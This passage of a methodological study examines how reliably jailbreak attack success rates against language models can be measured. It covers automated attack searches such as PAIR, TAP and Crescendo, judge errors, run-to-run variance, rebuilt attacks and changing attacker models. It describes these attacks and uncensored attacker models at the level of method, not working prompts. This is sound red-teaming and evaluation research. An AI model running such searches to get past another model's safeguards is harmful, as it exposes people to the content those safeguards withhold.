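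All these targets date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages don't show how well the attacks work on the models of late 2026. The methods are still in use. Strands Agents' *Attack strategies*, the documentation of a toolkit for AI agents, lists PAIR as a built-in attack, and both PyRIT and garak include TAP.

### The judge inside the search

With a fixed template, the judge evaluates replies after the test. In PAIR and TAP, its verdicts also determine when the search stops, so its errors affect the search. If the judge misses a successful jailbreak, the search continues and may find another. If it wrongly records a success, the search ends and the seed prompt counts as jailbroken.

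The second kind of error accumulates over many attempts. Suppose that a target never complies and that a judge mistakes one refusal in a hundred for a success. A test with one attempt per seed prompt would report an ASR of about 1%. If the errors were independent, a search with 90 attempts would report

1 − 0.99^90 ≈ 60%.

In practice, a judge would probably score similar refusals the same way, so its errors would not be independent and the true figure would be lower. Even so, a judge accurate enough for a one-shot test may count too many refusals as jailbreaks over a long search.

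Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4 matched the experts' verdict most often, at 88%, but wrongly recorded a success for 16% of the replies the experts had rejected. The researchers chose Llama Guard, a downloadable safety classifier from Meta, partly for its lower false-positive rate of 7%. Llama Guard missed 47% of the successes the experts had found, so PAIR's actual success rates may be higher than the published ones.

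In TAP, the same GPT-4 judge guided the search and produced the final scores. A search that keeps whatever a judge scores highest tends to find replies that the judge overrates. To check for this, Mehrotra and colleagues rated the replies by hand, without knowing which method had produced them. TAP's lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo was 40 percentage points under the GPT-4 judge and 18 under the human ratings.

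### What to record for a rerun

A rerun needs every setting that can affect the prompts. The table below lists the published values. Converters have no standard values, so their column lists what to record.

| Setting | Rephrasing converter | PAIR, 2024 revision | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Exact weights or dated version | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Vicuna 13B v1.5 |
| Attacker instructions | Full text | Three sets, one per strategy | One general set |
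| Attacker sampling | Temperature, top-p, random seed | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.1 |
| Attacker's memory | None | Its own conversation, cut to recent rounds if long | History of its branch |
| Size of search | One rewording | N = 30, K = 3 | *b* = 4, *w* = 10, *d* = 10 |
| Internal judge | None | Llama Guard, yes or no | GPT-4, from 1 to 10 |
| Topic check | None | None | GPT-4, yes or no |
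| Stopping rule | After one rewording | First success or K rounds | First score of 10 or depth *d* |
| Target's settings | Temperature, reply length, system prompt | Temperature 0, 150 tokens | Temperature 0 where possible, 150 tokens |

The judge and the topic check are also language models, so their versions and instructions belong in the record, as does the rule for retrying when the attacker model returns nothing usable. The attacker's instructions can matter as much as its weights. When Chao and colleagues removed the example attacks from PAIR's instructions, its ASR on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%.

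Published settings may be wrong. For example, TAP's stated top-p of 0.1 may be a misprint for PAIR's 0.9. Top-p limits a model to the most likely words whose combined probability reaches a given share. At 0.1, that would usually leave a single word, and the four revisions of a prompt would be nearly identical, which is hard to reconcile with the large benefit of branching. A tester should take such settings from the code that actually ran.

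Settings can also vary between versions of the same method. PyRIT's version of TAP has a default width of 3, depth of 5 and branching factor of 2, according to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack*. This allows about 30 queries, compared with 400 in the original TAP. The tester must also supply the judge and, in Microsoft's example, sets the success threshold at 0.7, whereas the original counted only the top score as a success.

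garak keeps TAP's original tree size but replaces both models: Ministral 8B writes the prompts and GPT-5 nano evaluates them. Its documentation describes a separate PAIR probe as equivalent to PAIR, yet lists a branching factor of 4 and has pruning switched on. Unless the code overrides those defaults, the probe runs a form of TAP. A third probe replays stored TAP prompts without any attacker model. It is the only one of the three that garak marks as active by default, so a "TAP" result from a standard garak scan probably comes from fixed prompts.

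Toolkits can also differ in how much of the conversation they send to the target. The published TAP algorithm sends each prompt in isolation, but Microsoft's documentation lists TAP among attacks that send several turns to the target, so the record should state whether the target received the earlier exchanges.

### Different prompts for different targets

PAIR and TAP use the same procedure on every target, but the prompts differ from target to target. In the tree example, the target gave a partial answer about protective equipment, so the attacker model asked for the rest. A target that refused in one sentence would have received a different third prompt.

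Fixing the attacker model's random seed makes only the first round repeatable. From the second round on, the attacker model's input includes the target's replies, so a one-word difference in a reply can change every later prompt, even between two runs on the same target.

The number of prompts also varies, because the search stops at the first success. A weak target may receive one prompt per seed prompt, while a strong one receives 90. This makes the share of prompts that succeeded a poor basis for comparing targets. A better measure is the share of seed prompts that led to a successful jailbreak within the same query limit.

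Even that comparison may not be fair. Each target faces different prompts, so one may score better only because its prompts happened to be easier to refuse. Computerised adaptive exams also give each student different questions, but examiners have already measured how difficult those questions are. Nobody has measured the difficulty of a prompt that an attacker model has just written. The attacker model may also be better at persuading models that resemble it. A target that explains its refusals gives the attacker model more information for revising its prompts than one that refuses curtly, so the two could get different scores even if they were equally likely to refuse any given prompt.

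An adaptive test can be defended as fair because real attackers also read refusals and try again. If a target's explanations help attackers get past it, that is a weakness, and identical prompts would conceal it. Identical prompts also favour a developer who has trained on them, as the stored suffixes did in the "purple" experiment. An adaptive test instead gives each target an attacker with the same resources.

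The second argument is better for claims about how well a model withstands an attacker with stated resources, provided the tester repeats the search often enough to average out luck. It does not support claims about why two models differ or whether an update fixed particular prompts, because those require testing with the same prompts. It also depends on how closely the attacker model resembles the attackers the tester is worried about. PAIR's published settings specify a quick search by a small model from 2023, and a target that withstands it may still fail against a skilled person or a stronger model.

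### When the attacker model fails

Some searches fail because of the attacker model, even though the target might have complied with a better prompt. Most obviously, the attacker may refuse to write a jailbreak, because developers train most models to decline harmful requests. The security firm NCC Group warns in *Proxying PyRIT for fun and profit* that most models would decline the role, and uses a version of Llama 3 without the usual refusals. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* also recommends an attacker model without content moderation. Chao and colleagues suspected that safety training was one reason GPT-3.5 did worse as PAIR's attacker than two smaller open models.

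If the software sends the attacker model's refusal to the target as though it were a prompt, the target has nothing harmful to answer. The judge then records a failed attack, which counts in the target's favor even though it was the attacker model that refused. This is likely to distort results most for the most dangerous seed prompts, because an attacker model is most likely to decline those. The target could then appear safest on those prompts even though they tested it least.

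Drifting off the goal is harder to notice. In an example from Mehrotra and colleagues, the goal is cutting down a stop sign. Asking how a criminal would do it is on topic, but asking how to repair a fallen sign is not. They found that most of the prompts from PAIR's attacker model were off topic, and that an off-topic prompt in the history made the next one more likely to be off topic too. This is why TAP deletes such prompts.

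Microsoft's guide to multi-turn attacks shows a similar detour in a run from June 2026. The attacker model's goal was to get instructions for an incendiary weapon with a drink-like name. Its first message was a request for a fiery mixed drink, and the target supplied a margarita recipe. Its second message named the weapon, and the target refused. The first message may have been a deliberate warm-up, but it used one of the two turns allowed.

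Off-topic prompts can raise a score as well as lower it. The judge in PAIR's 2024 revision receives the attack prompt and the reply, and is instructed to check whether the reply contains unsafe content, with no mention of the seed prompt. If the attacker model drifts to a different harmful request and the target complies, this judge can record a success even though the attack never reached its original goal. TAP's judge receives that goal and can reject such a reply.

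Malformed output is mainly a software problem. PAIR expects the attacker model to return its comment and new prompt in JSON, a structured text format, and a missing bracket can make the output unreadable. With open models, Chao and colleagues wrote the opening characters of the answer themselves and cut the text off at the first closing bracket. They could not do this with hosted models. In the first round, GPT-3.5 also tended to comment on a previous attempt that did not exist. Many providers now offer a mode that guarantees valid JSON, but valid JSON can still contain a refusal or an off-topic prompt.

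When an attacker model returns unusable output, the usual remedy is to ask again. PyRIT has a function that retries after a JSON error up to a maximum number of times, described in Microsoft's *pyrit.exceptions.pyrit_json_retry*, and garak lists a default limit of five attempts for its attacker model. If the retries run out, the tester has to decide how to count the seed prompt. Suppose an attacker model produces no usable prompt for 20 of 100 seed prompts, and the target complies on 40 of the other 80. The ASR is 40% if the tester counts the 20 as failed attacks and 50% if the tester leaves them out. Reporting the counts for compliance, non-compliance and no usable prompt lets readers calculate either figure and see how many apparent failures never reached the target.

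## How much scores change when a test is repeated or rebuilt

PAIR and TAP write different prompts on every run, but the share of seed prompts they succeed on could still stay about the same. How steady that share is depends on whether the tester repeats the test, by running the same software on the same target, or rebuilds it, by writing new software from a published description. Rebuilding can introduce differences that fixing the random seed doesn't remove.

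### Four sources of variation

Each outcome in a jailbreak test depends on the seed prompt the tester picked, the attack prompt the method made from it, the target's reply and the judge's verdict. A rule of probability called the law of total variance splits the variation in outcomes among these four. Let Y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let S, A and R stand for the seed prompt, the attack prompt and the reply. Then

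Var(Y) = Var[E(Y | S)] + E[Var(E(Y | S, A) | S)] + E[Var(E(Y | S, A, R) | S, A)] + E[Var(Y | S, A, R)].

Here E means an average, Var a variance, and whatever follows a vertical bar stays fixed. In order, the terms measure:

- how much success rates differ between seed prompts;
- how much they differ between attack prompts written for the same seed prompt;
- how much they differ between replies to the same attack prompt;
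- how much verdicts on the same reply differ.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the variation in ordinary benchmark scores into variation between questions and all other variation.

Fixed prompts remove only the second term. The target can still reply differently, the judge can still give a different verdict, and another tester may pick other seed prompts. Wording also still affects scores, because each seed prompt has only one wording and the chance effect of that wording is counted as part of the difference between seed prompts.

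To estimate the terms separately, a tester needs several attack prompts per seed prompt, several replies per attack prompt and several verdicts per reply. With one reply per attack prompt, the estimated effect of wording also includes the target's randomness. *Brittlebench* (2026), which makes a similar split for reworded benchmark questions, treats its figure for wording as an upper bound.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured several of these sources of variation. They attacked Vicuna 7B, alone and behind various safeguards, with the 100 seed prompts of the public benchmark JailbreakBench, running every attack three times. Their main attack was a genetic search, which recombines stock sentences in front of the request and keeps the most promising combinations. In a statistical model of the results, the seed prompt accounted for 69% of the variance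 in whether an attempt succeeded. The figure was 39% for a second attack, in which an attacker model rewrote prompts based on the target's replies. Fixing the prompts does not remove this source of variation, which was large for both attacks.

### What 100 seed prompts can show

Suppose that an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 seed prompts. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

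√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100),

or 4.6 percentage points. Two independent results of this kind must differ by about 13 points (1.96 × √2 × 4.6) before a tester can rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

The 4.6 points cover all four sources if results on different seed prompts are independent, so the figure is the same for a fixed template and an attacker model with the same ASR. The two methods differ when the tester repeats the test on the same seed prompts. If an attacker model succeeds 50% of the time on 50 of the seed prompts and 10% of the time on the other 50, its ASR averages 30% and varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. A fixed template would get the same score on every repeat if the target and judge were deterministic, but its score on 100 new seed prompts would still have the 4.6-point uncertainty.

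This uncertainty matters if the ASR is used as an estimate for a wider population of harmful requests, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the goal distribution. A tester who cares only about those 100 requests can ignore it.

An attacker model can also add variation that affects a whole run. Some attacks reuse tactics that worked on earlier seed prompts, so chance successes early in a run can raise the success rate on all the later prompts. The provider of a hosted attacker model may change it between runs. If such effects add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points to the overall score, the standard error rises from 4.6 points to √(4.6² + 5²), or 6.8 points, and the gap needed to tell two results apart rises from about 13 points to about 19.

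| Test, with an ASR of 30% | Standard error | Gap needed between two results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seed prompts, no run-wide variation | 4.6 | 13 |
| 100 seed prompts, run-wide deviation of 2 points | 5.0 | 14 |
| 100 seed prompts, run-wide deviation of 5 points | 6.8 | 19 |
| 1,000 seed prompts, run-wide deviation of 5 points | 5.2 | 14 |
| 100 seed prompts, average of four runs, run-wide deviation of 5 points | At most 5.2 | 14 |

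Adding seed prompts doesn't reduce variation that affects a whole run, so repeating the attack can be a better use of money. Four runs on 100 seed prompts take 400 searches and give about the same precision as one run on 1,000 seed prompts, which takes 1,000 searches.

A paired comparison of two targets on the same seed prompts can reduce the score gap needed to tell them apart, as it does for fixed templates. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Pairing lowers the gap needed from 11 points to 8, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The equivalent for an adaptive attack is to repeat the search for every seed prompt and average the results. Pairing doesn't remove run-wide variation, because each target still gets its own run of the attack.

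The standard-error formula fails when an attack never succeeds, because it gives an error of zero. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses an exact bound for this case. After n attempts without a success, the true rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 seed prompts. A tester needs 299 seed prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 1% of the time.

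### How much attacker models vary in practice

A run-wide standard deviation of five points is probably too high for an attack that keeps the same attacker model. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026) tests attacks that plant a document in a system's search results to stop it from answering. One of them, TabooRAG, generates and refines this document in several stages. Over five runs with the same questions and settings, its ASR had an average standard deviation of 2.1 points, and at most 2.7 for any combination of dataset and target. A rival attack that makes random changes to the text, one token at a time, averaged 4.2 points. These deviations also include chance variation on individual questions, so the run-wide part must be smaller.

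Very small tests can produce higher figures. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports three runs each of six experiments in which a language model played a con artist. The standard deviations ranged from 0 to 11.5 points and averaged 7.1. The scores are consistent with sets of only ten and six tasks, in which a single task is worth 10 or 17 points. Two of the experiments had a deviation of 5.8 points, which is the result when one of three runs has one more success in ten tasks than the other two.

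In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, the attacker model succeeded on 22%, 17% and 19% of the 100 seed prompts in three runs against Vicuna protected by a separate safety classifier. Chance differences on individual seed prompts could easily account for that spread, so there is no sign that anything raised or lowered the success rate across a whole run, though three runs could miss a small effect.

Stored prompts can give steady scores too. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that randomness changed JailbreakBench's attack success rates by at most 1 to 3 points, even when the target or judge was a hosted model.

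An attack's ASR can stay steady while the seed prompts it breaks change from run to run. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared runs using a correlation that equals 1 if two runs break exactly the same seed prompts and 0 if they overlap no more than by chance. On Vicuna without safeguards, the average correlation was 0.62 for the genetic search and 0.30 for the attacker model. The attacker model's ASR was 22%, so of every 22 seed prompts it broke in one run, only about 10 would break again in the next. For the genetic search, with an ASR of 74%, about 67 of every 74 would.

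The attacker model tried only 24 prompts per seed prompt, compared with a median of 720 for the genetic search, so its low correlation may be due to its shorter searches. Even so, a developer who used one run to decide what to fix would have missed many of the weaknesses that the next run found.

### Four attacks, five random seeds

A May 2026 study of how consistently jailbreaks work repeated four attacks with five random seeds each. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and Best-of-N. Crescendo begins with a harmless conversation and escalates over several turns. Best-of-N has no attacker model and randomly changes a prompt's text until one version works or it reaches 10,000 attempts. The study tested five open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and used two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges.

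The study introduces a metric called Consistency for Attack Success, which counts an attack as successful only if the judge rates the reply harmful k times in a row. PAIR's attack success rate (ASR) was 96% when one harmful verdict was required and 80% when ten were. If every reply had a 96% chance of being rated harmful each time, the ASR would have fallen to 0.96^10, or 66%. The smaller drop suggests that most replies got the same verdict nearly every time and a few were borderline.

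The metric seems to measure only the judge's consistency, although the study presents it as a test of whether a prompt keeps working. When the judge's temperature was zero, requiring ten verdicts gave the same ASR as requiring one. That would be unlikely if the target had written a new reply for each verdict. A prompt could therefore pass this test and still fail the next time someone sends it.

Changing the judge's temperature moved the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 54 points. The study's recommendations describe this as a fall at high temperature, while its conclusion mentions only a shift. The direction can vary. Suppose the judge calls a reply harmful 70% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it always gives the likelier verdict, so the reply counts as a success. At 1, the reply counts 70% of the time if the rule requires one harmful verdict, and 3% of the time if it requires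 ten out of ten. A reply with a 30% chance of a harmful verdict never counts at 0, but counts 30% of the time at 1 under the one-verdict rule. Raising the temperature can therefore move a one-verdict ASR in either direction, but it will nearly always lower a ten-verdict ASR.

The study also states that relying on one verdict inflated the ASR by 12 to 24 points in every configuration tested. This can't be true when the judge ran at temperature zero, because one verdict and ten verdicts gave the same result at that setting.

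Setting a judge's temperature to zero doesn't make its verdicts correct and may not make them repeatable. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their judge 6,474 pairs of identical requests at temperature zero, and the two verdicts differed in 4.7% of the pairs.

Changing the attack's random seed moved the ASR by up to 20 points in the consistency study, and PAIR and TAP varied less than Best-of-N. This is some evidence that using an attacker model doesn't necessarily make scores less stable than simple random edits do. But the evaluation set held only ten prompts, which is too few to rank the four attacks by stability. A 20-point change means that two prompts had a different outcome. Five seeds gave 50 runs, so PAIR's drop from 96% to 80% is a change from 48 successes to 40. An appendix bases the study's confidence intervals on 1,000 prompts and 5,000 runs, which would make them about ten times too narrow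 for a set of ten.

### Searches that almost always succeed

A search that continues until something works can give a very stable score because it eventually succeeds with almost every seed prompt. Suppose that, whatever the seed prompt, 1 attempt in 100 succeeds against one target and 1 in 1,000 against another. Both targets would get the same score despite this tenfold difference.

| Attempts allowed per seed prompt | Expected ASR, weaker target | Expected ASR, stronger target |
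|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

With 10,000 attempts, the limit for Best-of-N in the consistency study, both targets would score almost 100% on every repeat. The scores would be highly repeatable, but the tester couldn't tell from them that one target is ten times easier to break. An attack too weak to break either target would be just as repeatable, scoring 0% each time.

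One remedy is to report how the ASR grows with the number of attempts, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. The two targets' curves would differ clearly, even though they end at the same height. A tester who needs a single number can report the median number of attempts before the first success, which would be 69 for the weaker target and 693 for the stronger one. The tester can also choose a limit on attempts at which neither score is close to 0% or 100%.

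Stopping a search at the first success also favours lucky prompts, which may fail when retested. The consistency study therefore tried a stricter rule that accepted a prompt only after up to ten harmful verdicts in a row. Attacks had lost ASR when the final evaluation required repeated verdicts, and the stricter rule recovered as much as 30 points of that loss. The rule makes the search longer and still depends on the judge being right.

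### Changing the judge

Repeating a test with the same judge doesn't show how much the score depends on the choice of judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this on 141 replies to requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judge models rated each reply several times, under differently worded instructions and at different temperatures. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular replies added 16.7%. Rewording the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself. The requests were hazardous but didn't use jailbreaks, and most received plainly safe replies, so the shares may be different for jailbreaks.

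Messing's result is compatible with the 69% that Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to the seed prompt, because their figure describes single attempts and Messing's describes the average of a whole test. Averaging over 100 seed prompts divides the variance they contribute by 100, but it doesn't reduce the error from a judge that is too strict. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports both patterns on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The question was the largest source of variance in individual scores, but differences in the judges' strictness made up more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark's overall result.

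Messing estimates that using three judges, each with three versions of the instructions, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single judge. A full design with eight repeats of every verdict would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%.

Several judges may share the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and finds that, on attacked models, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance and greatly overestimated the attacks' success. The judge in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study underestimated it. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, that judge identified only 69% of the replies that a human annotator, one of the authors, counted as successes. It also refused to rule on 240 of 8,003 replies, many of them from successful attacks. Counting those refusals as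 failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards tested, and the same error would probably have recurred each time the test was repeated.

### Rebuilding 30 attacks from their papers

Another laboratory often has to rebuild an attack before it can repeat the test. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, automated this work and applied it to 30 published attacks. Their system has three main steps:

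1. A planner model turns the paper into a detailed specification, using the original code where it exists.
2. A coder model writes the attack as a module for a shared software library.
3. An auditor model checks the code against the specification line by line, and the coder corrects it until the auditor accepts it or the rounds run out.

The system rebuilt 30 attacks, taking an average of 28 minutes for each. It had usable original code for 22 of them and only the paper for the other eight. The researchers then ran each attack with the dataset, target and settings from its paper, and with the same judge where practical.

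On average, the rebuilt attacks scored only 0.26 points higher than the originals, because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. Ignoring direction, scores differed by an average of 5.7 points. PAIR rose from 62% to 64%, and TAP fell from 94% to 86%. The largest rise was 20 points and the largest fall was 16.

Three of the printed deviations don't match the original and rebuilt ASRs beside them. Recalculating from those ASRs leaves the average deviation at +0.26 and raises the average absolute deviation to 5.9 points. The recalculated deviations can also be compared by type of search.

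| How the attack finds its prompt | Number of attacks | Average size of deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Builds one prompt without searching | 16 | 6.0 points |
| Tries random variants | 5 | 4.1 points |
| Adapts from its own records, without the target's replies | 3 | 11.8 points |
| Revises prompts using the target's replies | 6 | 4.2 points |

Attacks that build one prompt deviated more than those that use feedback from the target, so the results don't support the idea that templates are easier to rebuild. They don't show that templates are harder to rebuild either. Attacks in the one-prompt group can use a helper model to write the prompt, so many aren't fixed templates. Three of the group's 16 attacks, two of them variants from the same paper, account for more than half of its total deviation. Without them, the average deviation is 3.4 points. DeepInception, a fixed template that the system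 copied almost word for word, went from 41.6% to 42.0%.

High scores also leave little room for deviation. GTA, a multi-turn attack based on scenarios from game theory, scored 100% in both versions, so a moderate difference in strength between them would not show up. Some deviation is due to chance. The original ASRs averaged 84%. Two independent tests of an attack with that ASR, on 50 seed prompts each, would differ by about 6 points on average even with identical software. Chance would matter less where the original and rebuilt tests used the same seed prompts.

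The procedure also corrected rebuilt attacks only when they scored too low. If a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the original, a coding agent looked for the cause and revised the attack. The system kept the revision if the score was no worse. Six attacks went through this step, having started an average of 16.2 points too low. Without it, the average difference from the original scores would have been about −1.8 points instead of +0.26. Four attacks remained more than 10 points above their originals. One of these had gained stronger retries during the rebuild, so it probably scored higher because it was a better attack than the original.

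The result also depends on which models do the rebuilding. Fang and colleagues rebuilt an attack called ReNeLLM five more times, each time replacing or removing one of the three models in their system. The original paper reported an ASR of 58.9%, and the standard version of the system produced 72.4%. The five alternatives scored between 54% and 66%. The researchers describe these lower scores as a loss of performance, but all five are closer to the original paper's score than the standard version's was.

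In a comparison of five attacks, access to the original code raised the average ASR by about 20 points over rebuilding from the paper alone. The gains depended mostly on how many details, such as default settings, retry rules and output formats, were in the code but missing from the paper. They don't show that templates are easier to rebuild from a description. EquaCode, a template-style attack that disguises a request as equations and code, gained 5.3 points, but ABJ, which revises its prompts using the target's replies, gained a similar 5.2. GTA gained 48.6 points, and an attack from the one-prompt group gained 34.8.

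## Comparing scores across time: replaced attacker models and ageing prompts

A developer that tests each new model with PAIR will want to know whether the attack success rate (ASR) is falling. Even if the software and seed prompts stay the same for years, the attacker model probably won't, because providers update and withdraw models and testers switch to better ones. A new attacker model may write better or worse prompts, so the ASR can change even if the target is as easy to break as before. A fixed set of prompts avoids this attacker drift but loses value because developers can train their models to refuse those prompts.

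### One attack, three attacker models

In PAIR's original tests, from 2023 and 2024, Chao and colleagues measured how much the choice of attacker model affected the results. They attacked Vicuna 13B on 100 seed prompts with three attacker models.

| Attacker model | Parameters, by their figures | ASR | Mean queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56 billion | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna 13B | 13 billion | 78% | 20.0 |
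| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three attacker models and did worst, so a generally stronger model is not necessarily a better attacker. Chao and colleagues suspected two causes, neither related to how well a model writes or reasons. One was its safety training, and the other was the format of its answers, which they could control less tightly on a hosted model.

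If a tester had replaced Mixtral with GPT-3.5 between two tests of Vicuna, the ASR would have dropped by 19 points, and the tester might have concluded that Vicuna had become harder to jailbreak. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large on 100 seed prompts. It could more easily explain the ten-point gap between Mixtral and Vicuna as attackers, especially as the same paper elsewhere reports 93% for what looks like the same Mixtral set-up.

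*Red-TTT* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker model is harder to hold constant, because it keeps training while it works on a seed prompt. With a budget of 120 samples, the attack reached an average ASR of 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for a baseline that only drew repeated samples. To rerun such an attack, a tester has to record the training procedure as well as the attacker's starting weights.

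### How the attacker changes

Testers and toolkit developers sometimes replace the attacker model on purpose. For example, garak's version of TAP uses Ministral 8B to write prompts where the original used Vicuna. A garak user who compares a new TAP score with one from the 2023 paper is comparing two attackers as well as two targets.

A provider can also change a model without changing its name. Evertz and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more than three times as often on one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as on the version before it. They tested these models as targets, but two versions that differ so much may also differ as attackers. To catch unannounced updates, testers can send the attacker model the same stored requests before every test and check whether it still refuses about as many.

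Once a model is retired, gaps in its test results can no longer be filled. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on two public sets of harmful requests. Anthropic had deprecated the model by the time they ran a third set, so they used Claude Sonnet 4 for that one. The two Claude models were therefore never tested on the same set, and the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the requests. Losing the attacker model would have done more damage, because GPT-5.1 alone rewrote the requests for every target in the study.

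A replacement may also refuse to write attacks. *ATTCK-R* (2026) reports that most of the instruction-tuned models it tried as attackers refused, even when told the task was a safety test. Only models from the Qwen-3 family complied consistently across all the goals. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write an attack. Owiredu-Ashley then trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B to write attacks, but it also refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini therefore faced about 38 attacks in 41 rounds.

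These cases compare different models and don't follow one attacker through an update. But they show how an upgrade could make a target appear safer simply because the new attacker refuses more often. (Owiredu-Ashley uses "attacker drift" in another sense, for an attacker model that gradually abandons its goal during a long conversation.)

### The capability gap

Stronger models do tend to be better attackers once their refusals are removed. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. They first fine-tuned the attackers on nearly 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals, then ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP on 50 seed prompts from the public benchmark HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per seed prompt. For each pair, they kept the score of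 the best attack.

They measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. An attacker's average ASR rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For a given target, they found a relationship with the capability gap, δ, which they defined as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The gap is zero when the two models do equally well on the exam and negative when the target does better. They then fitted a straight line to the logit of the ASR:

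logit(ASR) = kδ + b.

This line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages. The median values across targets were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give an ASR of 31% when attacker and target are equally capable.

The curve shows how attacker drift can hide progress. Suppose that one generation of models scores 50% on the exam and the next scores 62%. The median curve predicts these success rates:

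| | Target scoring 50% | Target scoring 62% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker scoring 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Attacker scoring 62% | 51% | 31% |

A tester who always uses an attacker from the same generation as the target would report 31% both times, even though either attacker would succeed much less often against the newer target than against the older one.

Some evidence suggests that the relationship extends beyond the models used to fit it. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets came close to the results on closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google, all of which were more capable than any attacker in the study. But four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training and left Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B out of the median curve.

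The exam is also an indirect measure of attacking skill. Attack success correlated most strongly with the exam's social-science sections, perhaps because persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. A small model trained to write jailbreaks could do much better than its exam score suggests. Because the study removed the attackers' refusals, its curve doesn't predict how well an ordinary hosted model will perform as an attacker. That is probably why GPT-3.5's poor performance in PAIR doesn't contradict the trend.

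The study compared models available at about the same time, so using the curve to predict scores for future models is an extrapolation. Panfilov and colleagues extrapolate in this way for human testers, assuming that people score 89.8% on the exam. They forecast that human testers will become less effective as models overtake them. That forecast depends on future attacks resembling the four they tested.

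Replacing the judge inside the search can also change a score. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and several judges. The best-of-25 rate barely changed, because a separate judge checked all 25 attempts afterwards. But the success rate of the prompt that the internal judge ranked highest rose with that judge's capability. A tester who reports only the top-ranked prompt therefore has to keep the internal judge constant too.

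### Running old and new attackers together

A hypothetical example with four invented success rates illustrates the remedy for attacker drift. A developer releases a new version of its model, and its testers replace their attacker model in the same year.

| | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 40% | 22% |
| New attacker | 61% | 38% |

The target improved considerably. The ASR fell by 18 points with the old attacker and by 23 points with the new one. But each year's report would use that year's attacker, so the published figures would be 40% and then 38%, which would suggest almost no progress because the new attacker is stronger.

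Let S(a, t) be the ASR of attacker a on target t. The published change can be split in two:

S(new, new) − S(old, old) = [S(old, new) − S(old, old)] + [S(new, new) − S(old, new)].

The total change of −2 is the sum of −18 from the first bracket and +16 from the second. The first bracket changes the target but keeps the old attacker, so it measures the target's improvement. The second changes the attacker but keeps the new target, so it measures attacker drift.

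The testers already have S(old, old) from last year and need S(new, new) for this year's report. The only missing figure is S(old, new), the old attacker's score on the new target. Testers who replace an attacker model should therefore run both the old and new attackers for one release. The old attacker's score completes the existing series, and the new attacker's score starts the next one. Statisticians use a similar overlap when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. The overlap requires one extra test and works even if the old target is no longer available.

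If the old target is still available, the testers should run the new attacker on it too. Suppose this fourth test had given 39% instead of 61%. The new attacker's success rate would then have fallen by only one point between the two targets, compared with 18 for the old attacker. The most likely explanation would be that the developer had trained the new target to resist the old attacker's usual tricks and little else. The testers couldn't have learned this from the other three scores, which would be the same in both cases.

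Even with the overlap, testers can't treat the two series as one. If the next release scores 30% with the new attacker, they can't add that eight-point fall to the earlier 18, because a point means something different with a stronger attacker. Odds are a better basis for comparison. In the table, the odds of a successful attack fell by 58% with the old attacker and 61% with the new one, a closer match than the falls of 18 and 23 points. If every target had the same slope k in the capability-gap formula, changing the attacker would multiply the odds by the same factor for all of them, and testers could join the two series. In practice the slopes vary, so it's safer to plot two lines that overlap at one release.

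With 100 seed prompts in each test, the 95% interval around the 18-point improvement would run from about 5 to 31 points, ignoring any precision gained from pairing. Chance alone could easily produce the five-point difference between the two attackers' estimates.

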